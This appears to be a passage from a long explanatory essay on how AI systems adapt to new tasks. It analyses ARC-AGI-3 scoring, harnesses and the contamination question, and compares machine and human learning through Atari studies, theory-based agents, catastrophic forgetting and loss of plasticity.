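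*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains how the designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games depend on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

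Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player learn the controls, while later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for a contest.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before. The foundation's statement that humans solve 100 per cent of the games means that somebody solved each one, although a typical person would not solve them all.

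### What the score counts

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with a person. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

If the person needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio of the person's actions to the agent's lowers the scores of agents that win by trying everything.

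Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each scores 25 per cent.

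The scoring rules have changed slightly since the launch. The baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players, and no level could score more than 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Since April, the baseline has been the upper median of the players who finished the level, which is easier to match. An agent that is up to 15 per cent more efficient than the baseline now also gets some extra credit, which can offset losses on other levels.

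People would also score below 100 per cent on this scale. A player who took one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would get 44 per cent, and one who gave up halfway would get less. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put the statement "Humans score 100%" beside a score of 0.26 per cent for AI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is the share of games that somebody solved and the second measures efficiency.

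The score counts only actions that change the game, not reasoning, tool calls, time or money. An agent can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run under standard conditions cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 a game. The only limit on effort is that the foundation, to save money, stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human median for a level. The agent that needed 100 actions in the example would therefore score zero in practice.

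The score also doesn't reflect what the system practised before the test, although Chollet's definition of intelligence does. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system uses its experience of the game it is playing, so two systems with very different training can get the same score.

### From half a per cent to 81

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on the foundation's study of 160 attempts by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Both also scored below 1 per cent. The models often identified what a control did but failed to combine such facts into an understanding of the game. By its sixth move in cd82, Opus 4.7 had found how to turn the bucket and pour the paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the bucket first.

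The models also misidentified new games as old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 interpreted a key-matching game as a possible version of Breakout, with bricks at the top and a bat, and wasted its moves on that theory. Pretraining hurt performance here because the model applied knowledge of the wrong game.

Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. In the results that the foundation announced on 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

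| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | |

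Only the middle column compares the models on the same software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had run on different software.

The scoring formula accounts for part of the sudden rise in scores. If successive versions of an agent finish every level but need 4, 2 and 1.25 times as many actions as the human baseline, they score about 6, 25 and 64 per cent. A version that needs six times as many scores zero, because the foundation stops it early. Steady improvement can therefore look like a breakthrough, but the formula cannot explain why models that used to get stuck on the second level now finish whole games.

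### The offline contest

Anyone can enter the foundation's contest, but the systems must run offline, so they can't call the large commercial models over the internet. Winners must also publish their code. Tufa Labs, a research company, won the 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. The $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100 per cent, remains unclaimed.

Faisal doesn't describe how the winning system worked, but two of the company's earlier entries show how its approach had changed. In a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, the company won with a score of 12.58 per cent. Its program used a small convolutional network, trained by RL, to predict which actions would change the picture, then focused its search on those actions. This is a sensible way to avoid useless clicks, but it involves little understanding of the game, and the program would lose points under the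 present scoring for the number of actions it takes.

In June 2026 Tufa Labs won an interim prize with an entry called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Code is useful because a program can easily measure a grid exactly. It can list the cells that changed after a move, or test whether a proposed rule fits everything seen so far, without taking another action in the game.

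Tufa Labs' 72.56 per cent is not directly comparable with the scores in the table, because the contest uses a different half of the private games and the entrants built their systems for this one benchmark. But the result shows that a system can score highly without being able to do much else.

### How much may the model remember?

At each turn, the standard harness gives the model the current state of the game and the model's previous reply. Private reasoning that the model didn't include in its reply is lost. The model can write itself notes, but it has to predict at every move what will matter later.

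OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this had held Sol back. OpenAI turned on two features of its programming interface. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when it no longer fits in the context window. OpenAI says Sol then solved all six levels of the game cd82. No leading model had got past the first level in the official tests.

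Sol scored 38.3 per cent with these settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI claims in the title of its own write-up to have tripled its scores, but a rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent would be nearly fivefold, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

Chollet replied that harnesses are not allowed if people built them to solve the benchmark or if they contain knowledge of its format. General settings are allowed if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He accepted that comparisons would be less fair if companies used different settings, but thought this tolerable if they reported the settings and the cost.

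The foundation tested Astra with and without a "provider adapter" and published both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapter did for Astra what the two settings had done for Sol. With it, the score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This figure is presumably from the test with the adapter, since it would be hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7 per cent. Based on the higher score, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

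The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping a good record of the game seems to have mattered more than reasoning about each move. This fits the experiments on AdA, where the length and kind of memory both made a large difference.

Faisal's December figures show the same pattern for Gemini 4 Argon, whose score nearly doubled with an adapter. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, but Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether Fable would still lead if both models used their providers' settings.

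### Harnesses that people build for the games

A harness can contain much more than memory. In an experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87 with a harness from Duke University that lets a model search its past moves by writing code, and zero without the harness. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness.

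TR87 was not one of the three games that the researchers had worked on, and the paper says they had no access to the others. If so, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, which shows that a harness can help very unevenly. The foundation drew a stronger conclusion, that success with such harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder likewise described TR87 as a known game. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, a member of the Duke team, later won first place in the contest's paper track with a similar idea, a complete history of the game that the model searches with code.

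Scores on the public games show very little. To make this point, the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human players' moves. The foundation keeps a separate leaderboard for people who use their own harnesses, but does not check the scores they submit. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, up from 30.2 per cent without one. That result is hard to interpret without knowing whether NVIDIA designed the harness for these games and whether the test included the private games.

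### Which system is being tested?

A person who plays these games reasons and remembers with the same brain. In a language-model agent, the weights, the record of past moves and the tools for searching that record are separate parts, and engineers can replace one without changing the others. So Astra with the standard harness and Astra with the adapter are two different systems with the same weights.

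Either can still count as the same system across games, because nobody changes anything between one game and the next. A general-purpose adapter is no worse than a fixed set of hyperparameters by the test used for DQN and its successors, and it contains no information about any game. The foundation's argument that a general AI shouldn't need outside help with new tasks is a good objection to a harness full of hints, but a poor one to memory, which people also need.

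The adapter score is therefore the better measure of what a complete system can do with fixed weights. The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, though it partly measures how well a model takes notes. The Duke harness is harder to judge. It stays the same from game to game, but its designers had studied three of the games and may have built some of their understanding of the benchmark into it.

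The foundation expects good ideas from harnesses to move into the models. Users first prompted models to reason step by step, and companies later trained models to do it without being asked. If memory also moves into the models, the distinction between model and harness will depend on how a company packages its product.

### Training during the test

Many ARC contestants update a network's weights while solving the test, a method called test-time training. It helped raise the best score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles to 53.5 per cent in the 2024 contest. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won with 24 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and artificially generated puzzles.

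In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde takes a small transformer with no pretraining and trains it at test time for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data include the training puzzles and the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, but not the test answers. The model then solves 44 per cent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set.

This counts as retraining, even though no person has to intervene. Vakde's system is therefore general in the first sense, as DQN was, but not in the third. It does train far faster than DQN did.

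ARC-AGI-3's score doesn't show whether a system adapted through this kind of retraining or through memory. Updating the weights doesn't change the state of the game, so it doesn't count as an action, and neither does reasoning or searching a record. A system could in principle retrain itself for an hour between two moves without lowering its score. Faisal credits "test-time adaptation" for part of the progress in the 2026 contests, but that phrase can cover both changes to the weights and changes to memory. Code that a model writes for itself during a game, as The Duck does, is also a form of memory outside the weights, and a person can read it.

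### Better reasoning, or practice on similar puzzles?

The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months has two main explanations. Models may have become better at reasoning about unfamiliar situations in general, or developers may have trained them on games like these once the format was public.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which improved its exploration and planning. The model solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. It translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. The foundation observed something similar in Astra, which reduced games to logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening.

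This behaviour looks very different from mistaking a game for Breakout, and it is good evidence that the models had a better method. We can't tell much from it about where they got the method, because a model could learn to write down rules and test them from scientific text, from RL on programming, or from a few million practice games.

The foundation believes that practice inflated scores on its earlier puzzles. Developers can ask a model to invent more puzzles, let it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With enough repetition, this covers most kinds of puzzle a test can contain. As evidence, the foundation cites a line in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that correctly matched numbers to colours in the ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

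The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for because they differ from the public ones. But a game with a clear winning condition is ideal for RL with verifiable rewards, since a program can check whether the model has won. A company with enough money could commission thousands of such games to train on. Although the foundation tries to discount this kind of preparation and can choose the harness for its tests, it cannot inspect a company's training data.

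The best evidence for the practice explanation comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5 to 30.2 per cent. On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. On another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

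The model stated the rules before trying any moves, which is hard to explain as adaptation. It must have recognised the type of puzzle. Ning says that the results fit training on this genre of game, but that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The gain on Witness could also look smaller because of a difference in scoring, for example if Witness doesn't square the efficiency. And the harder puzzle is only one case.

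The developers could settle much of this, but they have disclosed very little. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have prepared for it, though this doesn't show that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, which may or may not have included practice on similar games.

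The two explanations are also compatible. DeepMind gave AdA billions of practice tasks so that it would learn how to explore, and it still adapted to new tasks. Even if Astra trained on many puzzle games, the private games were probably new to it, and it worked out their rules with fixed weights. That is generality in the third sense, across a family of small, closed games in which every action has a clear effect. Practice would affect how far the ability extends beyond that family.

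We cannot answer that question from Astra's near-perfect score. The foundation declined to call Astra an AGI, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* quotes its warning that the benchmark is a limited test in closed environments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two leaders from December, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

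## How does this compare with the way people learn?

The people who tested ARC-AGI-3's games typically spent about seven minutes on each attempt. Studies of Atari players also show people learning this quickly and suggest some reasons why.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues paid people online to spend at least 15 minutes playing an Atari game that was new to them. The players knew which keys to use but not the rules. The researchers chose two games in which people do better than a fully trained Double DQN (an improved version of DQN) and two in which people do worse.

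Players beat random play within their first minute. In three of the four games, they reached the score of DeepMind's human reference player within the 15 minutes, and in the fourth, Amidar, they had made good progress toward it. In all four, they took a few minutes to pass the score Double DQN reached after 115 hours of play.

The comparison with the reference player is a little generous to the players. Each player's score was their best so far, while the reference score was an average over about 20 games, and a person's best game is usually well above their average. But this could hardly explain a gap between a few minutes and 115 hours.

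The researchers then tried to find out what helped people play Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. One group played with the animals blurred, another first watched a video of a good player for a minute and a half, and a third first read the original manual.

| Condition | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|
| Normal | 356 |
| Animals blurred | 417 |
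| After watching another player | 1,144 |
| After reading the manual | 1,848 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The manual's effect is more revealing. A manual contains no joystick movements to copy, so it can only have helped people by explaining how the game works. DQN could not have used the manual, although a language model could.

### Two hours for the machine

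The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. This is just under two hours of play per game, roughly the practice time of the human reference player. In 2019, a good agent with this much practice had a median human-normalised score of about 14 per cent.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that EfficientZero raised the median to 109 per cent and the mean to 194 per cent, and that DQN needed 500 times as much data to do about as well. EfficientZero is a version of MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and moves, and two hours of play contain too little of that information to train it well. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict the internal state it will compute from the next frame, so it learns from every frame.

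Another change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. This avoids errors that would otherwise build up during the search, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. For example, if a Pong player leaves the bat still while the ball approaches, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict on which frame.

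BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), reached a similar standard without searching ahead. It uses a much larger network than earlier agents of its kind and trains repeatedly on the same stored experience. The percentages below are calculated from the scores published with BBF.

| Game | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,432% | 1,281% |
| Asterix | 306% | 45% |
| Crazy Climber | 292% | 190% |
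| Bank Heist | 46% | 97% |
| Battle Zone | 33% | 63% |
| Amidar | 8% | 14% |
| Alien | 8% | 14% |

EfficientZero beat the human reference in 14 of the 26 games and BBF in 12. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved on the original with less search, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called V2 the state of the art.

Progress since then has been modest. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. They report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. If an agent scores 10, 90, 110 and 1,200 per cent in four games, its mean is 353 per cent but its interquartile mean is 100. The five networks together scored 96 per cent and a single BBF scored 84, but the five used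 about eight times as much computation. The researchers trained both agents less intensively than BBF's best setting allows, so neither score is a record.

### Does an equal score mean equal learning?

There are several reasons to doubt that machines now learn Atari games as fast as people do, even though a median above 100 per cent after two hours suggests it.

The choice of games favours the agents. As Feigenbaum and colleagues note, the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory, so Montezuma's Revenge is not among them. The agent built by Kapturowski and colleagues needed 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play, to beat the reference player in all 57 standard games. The reference player also scores far below the best human players. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record at 123,000 per cent on the same scale, about 11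 times the score of the best agent it lists.

The agents and people are also good at different games. The agents excel at Breakout, where quick and accurate movements matter most, and do badly at Alien and Amidar, where the player has to move through a maze while avoiding enemies. People came close to the reference score in Amidar within 15 minutes, whereas BBF got only 14 per cent of the way there in two hours. In Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, the reference player scores 29.6, but *NASDAQ* (2026) lists DreamerV3's score as zero. An agent has no reward to learn from until it reaches the other side, while a person can see that the aim is to cross.

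A good score can also hide a poor understanding of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) is about agents that play Pong well although their learned models of it are weak. A more demanding test is to change the goal. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues suggested asking a Frostbite player to die as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by only a small margin. Somebody who has learned the game can try either goal immediately. An agent that has learned only which moves lead to points would have to be trained again for each one. Lake and colleagues wrote that people need "little or no retraining or reconfiguration", which is almost exactly the definition of generality that Hassabis used in the same year.

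### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of information at a time, keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

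| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As the textured version, but no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
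| All of this information hidden | 20 | 40 |

The most useful knowledge was also the most general. Recognising a key helped players less than knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. Nearly all players went to the key first when they could recognise the key and the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks.

The redrawn games might have been harder to look at, so the researchers also tested an RL agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, or the objects themselves, did not significantly affect the agent. Hiding visual similarity nearly doubled the practice it needed, probably because a convolutional network has an assumption of visual similarity built in.

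Twenty minutes is probably an underestimate for the hardest version, since many players gave up before finishing. The people who finished were still much faster than an RL agent. In an even simpler game, the agent needed about 4 million actions, compared with about 3,000 for people. Players of the hardest version also still had some useful knowledge, such as that the left arrow moves the character left, that things fall down, and that a game has a goal.

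What people know about particular objects helps only when the game follows the same conventions. A player who recognises a key and a door knows what to do with them, but knowing about real birds is little help in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. This is one reason why blurring the animals in the Frostbite experiment had no clear effect, which seems to conflict with the results above. The other is that the blurring left the ice, water and igloo recognisable.

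It can also mislead them. In another game, a princess stood in plain view and rewards were hidden in the empty space around her. All the players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning a game as a theory

To explain why people learn quickly, Lake and colleagues proposed that even infants have intuitive physics, a rough understanding that objects persist, hold together and move along continuous paths. On this account, infants also have intuitive psychology, which leads them to see some moving things as agents with goals. Children and adults build on this by forming causal models, which represent what makes things happen rather than only what tends to happen together. These models are compositional, meaning that people build new ideas from parts they already have. Someone seeing a self-balancing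 scooter for the first time can recognise its wheels, platform and handlebar, and guess how to ride it.

DQN has none of this, but Schema Networks have some of it because they learn causal rules about objects. They could still play Breakout when researchers moved the bat.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, turned this account into a working program called EMPA. It represents a game as a short list of rules, which specify how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. EMPA finds the rules by Bayesian inference:

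p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) · p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate set of rules. EMPA starts with every candidate equally likely, so p(θ) doesn't affect their ranking, and the best candidates are those that make the observed events most probable. Because EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, it can rule out an enormous number of candidates from a single event. For example, if the player touches a red block and the block vanishes, EMPA rules out every candidate in which red blocks are walls.

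EMPA explores by planning moves that cause contacts it has not yet seen between objects. A game with six kinds of object has only 15 pairs of different kinds to test, whereas an agent moving at random would spend most of its time bumping into walls. Once EMPA has a theory of the game, it simulates play to find a sequence of moves that should win. It gives itself small rewards for approaching objects that matter, since the real reward often comes only at the end.

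The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Everybody saw only plain coloured blocks, with the colours shuffled between players, so nobody could recognise a key. The measure of efficiency was

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

Efficiency here is the share of a game's levels won, multiplied by the number of levels won per step. A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005, or 0.005, and one who wins two levels in as many steps scores 0.4 × 0.002, or 0.0008. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves, it failed at many of the games it could win before.

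These results show that an agent that learns explicit rules can match the speed of human learning. They are weaker evidence that people learn this way, or that the method would work elsewhere. EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture. More importantly, it writes its theories in a subset of the language used to write the games, so the correct theory was nearly always among its candidates. No such language exists for driving or cooking. Tsividis and colleagues accept that it is an open question how well the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less closely.

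Language models have since done something similar without a fixed list of rules. In ARC-AGI-3, The Duck did it with code and Opus 5 with equations. Since GPT-6 Astra's results on that benchmark, people no longer clearly need fewer actions than models do, at least in small games where every action has an obvious effect.

### Is childhood a kind of pretraining?

A common objection to studies of how quickly people learn is that they compare experienced adults with untrained networks. Tsividis and colleagues themselves call the comparison with Double DQN's early scores unfair, because people come to a game with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to process images. On this view, evolution and childhood are the human equivalent of pretraining, and learning Frostbite in 15 minutes is more like fine-tuning.

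The evidence from infants supports part of the reply. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. People therefore acquire this knowledge in roughly the order of its importance in the platform game, with the most helpful first.

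A person's total experience is also large, though not by the standards of RL. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, or 13 years. DQN had 38 days of play per game, but Agent57 had about 42 years, and the Adaptive Agent had a century or more in XLand. A person therefore learns to talk, cook, ride a bicycle and play Frostbite with less experience than some agents have had of a single kind of game. The difference is even greater for language. A 12-year-old has probably heard and read no more than about 100 million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions.

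Evolution could make up for some of this. It resembles the slow algorithm in RL², which adjusts a learner over many lifetimes so that it learns quickly within one. But the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, much of it about parts of the body other than the brain. It could specify a good learning rule and a tendency to notice objects, but it is far too small to hold the contents of the web.

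The reply explains why an untrained network learns slowly, and it makes pretraining look like a reasonable substitute for a childhood, but it does not show that pretraining is as efficient. It also does not address how people keep learning after childhood, unlike a network whose weights are frozen after pretraining. An adult who has learned Frostbite can still play it a month later, even after using the same brain to learn other things.

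### Forgetting the last task

An RL agent that keeps training has trouble doing this. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, in which learning a tenth game can wipe out what the agent learned about the first. The two games with errors (w − 1)² and (w + 1)² show how it happens. If a network trains on the first game until w is 1, its error there is zero. If it then trains only on the second, w moves to −1 and the error on the first game rises to 4, because the second game's data contain no information about the first.

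One remedy for forgetting is to keep practising the old tasks from stored experience. DQN's replay memory does this within a single game, but it holds only the latest million frames, so a million frames of a new game would replace everything from the old one. Keeping everything would solve that problem, but storage and training time would grow with every task.

Another remedy makes important weights harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017. When the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

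loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ*_i is the value of weight i at the end of task A, and F_i estimates how much task A depends on that weight. The setting λ controls how strongly the network protects old knowledge. Weights that task A hardly used remain free to change.

The method works when there are enough free weights. In the two-game example there is only one weight, and both games depend on it. A penalty equal to the first game's error would pull w back to 0, where the error is 1 on both games, the same poor compromise as joint training. As a network protects more weights, it also has less room for new tasks.

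More recent work applies similar ideas to language models. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that were unusually active on the new facts. Learning these facts lowered the model's score on a set of older questions by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they updated all the weights. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on a new task, because it changes the model's behaviour less. This agrees with Huan and colleagues' results from training on mathematics.

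### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. This is a different problem from forgetting, since a network could remember every old task and still be unable to learn a new one. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks. In each task, it had to tell apart a new pair of object types in photographs. They tested it only on the pair it had just studied, so forgetting could not affect the score. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network. A network that kept its ability to learn should have done at least as well on later tasks, because they were no harder and it had more experience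 of photographs.

The same thing happened in RL. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the friction between its feet and the ground every 2 million steps. Standard PPO adapted well at first and then did worse and worse.

More and more units in the networks had become inactive. A typical unit outputs zero when its input is negative. If its weights drift so far that the input is always negative, the unit always outputs zero, and the usual training rule gives it no signal to revive it. The remaining weights tended to grow, which makes each update smaller relative to the weights, and the remaining units became more alike. Ordinary training never restores the variety of the small random weights that a new network starts with.

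Dohare and colleagues therefore proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps adding a little of it back. The method tracks how useful each unit is:

u ← η·u + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output, Σ|w_out| is the total size of its outgoing weights, and η, a number just below 1, makes u a running average. A unit with a typical output of 2 and outgoing weights totalling 0.5 has a usefulness of about 1, while a unit with an output of 0.1 and weights totalling 0.3 has a usefulness of about 0.03. Occasionally, the method replaces one of the least useful units with a new one. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so the replacement causes no sudden change in behaviour. The method does not remove the new unit until it has had time to learn.

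With this change, the networks kept learning through thousands of tasks. An L2 penalty also helped considerably. But continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting and could even make it worse, since a unit that was essential for an earlier task may look useless during a different one.

The problem also affects agents that learn only one game. BBF periodically resets parts of its network and relearns from stored experience, and Feigenbaum and colleagues list these resets among the techniques that let it benefit from a larger network. Resetting is practical when the agent has only two hours of Atari play to store and relearn from. A robot that had to relearn part of its skill every few weeks would need to store years of experience, and would perform worse for a while after every reset.

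### Improving with nobody to help

A network that never forgot and never lost its plasticity would still need something to learn from. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can improve through its own exploration. It uses ten Game Boy games from five series, with 50 short tasks in each, such as unlocking a door or defeating an enemy with a bomb. The agent can practise without a time limit in the first game of a series, but it gets no rewards, demonstrations or instructions while it practises. It then attempts tasks in that game and in another from the same series that it has never played.

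Without practice, the best model they tried, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3 per cent of the tasks. They tested only the smaller commercial models, so larger ones may do better. They also did not measure how many tasks people complete. They then gave Gemma-4-31B, an open model, three ways of improving itself.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No practice | 40.7% |
| Exploring out of curiosity, then writing a guide | 41.5% |
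| Learning to predict the next screen | about 39% |
| Setting itself tasks and copying its successes | 22.6% |

In the most successful method, an RL agent earns a reward for reaching screens unlike any it has seen:

r = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier screen)

A language model then studies what led to the most novel screens and writes a guide. For the detective game Deja Vu, it found that the player must click the eye icon before clicking an object to inspect it. The guides raised the success rate from 72 to 88 per cent in one Bomberman game but lowered it in several others, so the average hardly changed. The language model's weights don't change and whatever it learns is in the guide, so it is more like a person who keeps good notes than one who gets better with practice.

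In the worst method, the model proposed tasks, attempted them, judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and trained on the attempts it judged successful. Its success rate in Pokémon Crystal fell from 36 to 4 per cent. The researchers suspect that it often judged wrongly and so trained on its own mistakes.

Ashok and colleagues also had an agent play whole Pokémon games. In Pokémon Red, it planned from the first frame to trigger a particular scene with a character it had not yet met, a scene it could only have learned about in pretraining. It chose its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next town before getting stuck. In Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game that models have learned little about, it needed to walk south to a neighbouring town to get its first Pokémon, but it never left the starting town.

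These results are consistent with what Hassabis said in an interview at Davos in January 2026, which Kantrowitz published in full in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. Hassabis said that keeping a user's data in a model's context window was not enough, and that ideally the system would have something that "actually changes the model over time", a technique that "has not been cracked yet". He noted that AlphaZero had kept learning from its own play, but only in games, which are much easier than the real world.

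### Could reward alone be enough?

Some leading RL researchers think that RL can close these gaps without much built-in knowledge. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued for this in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment.

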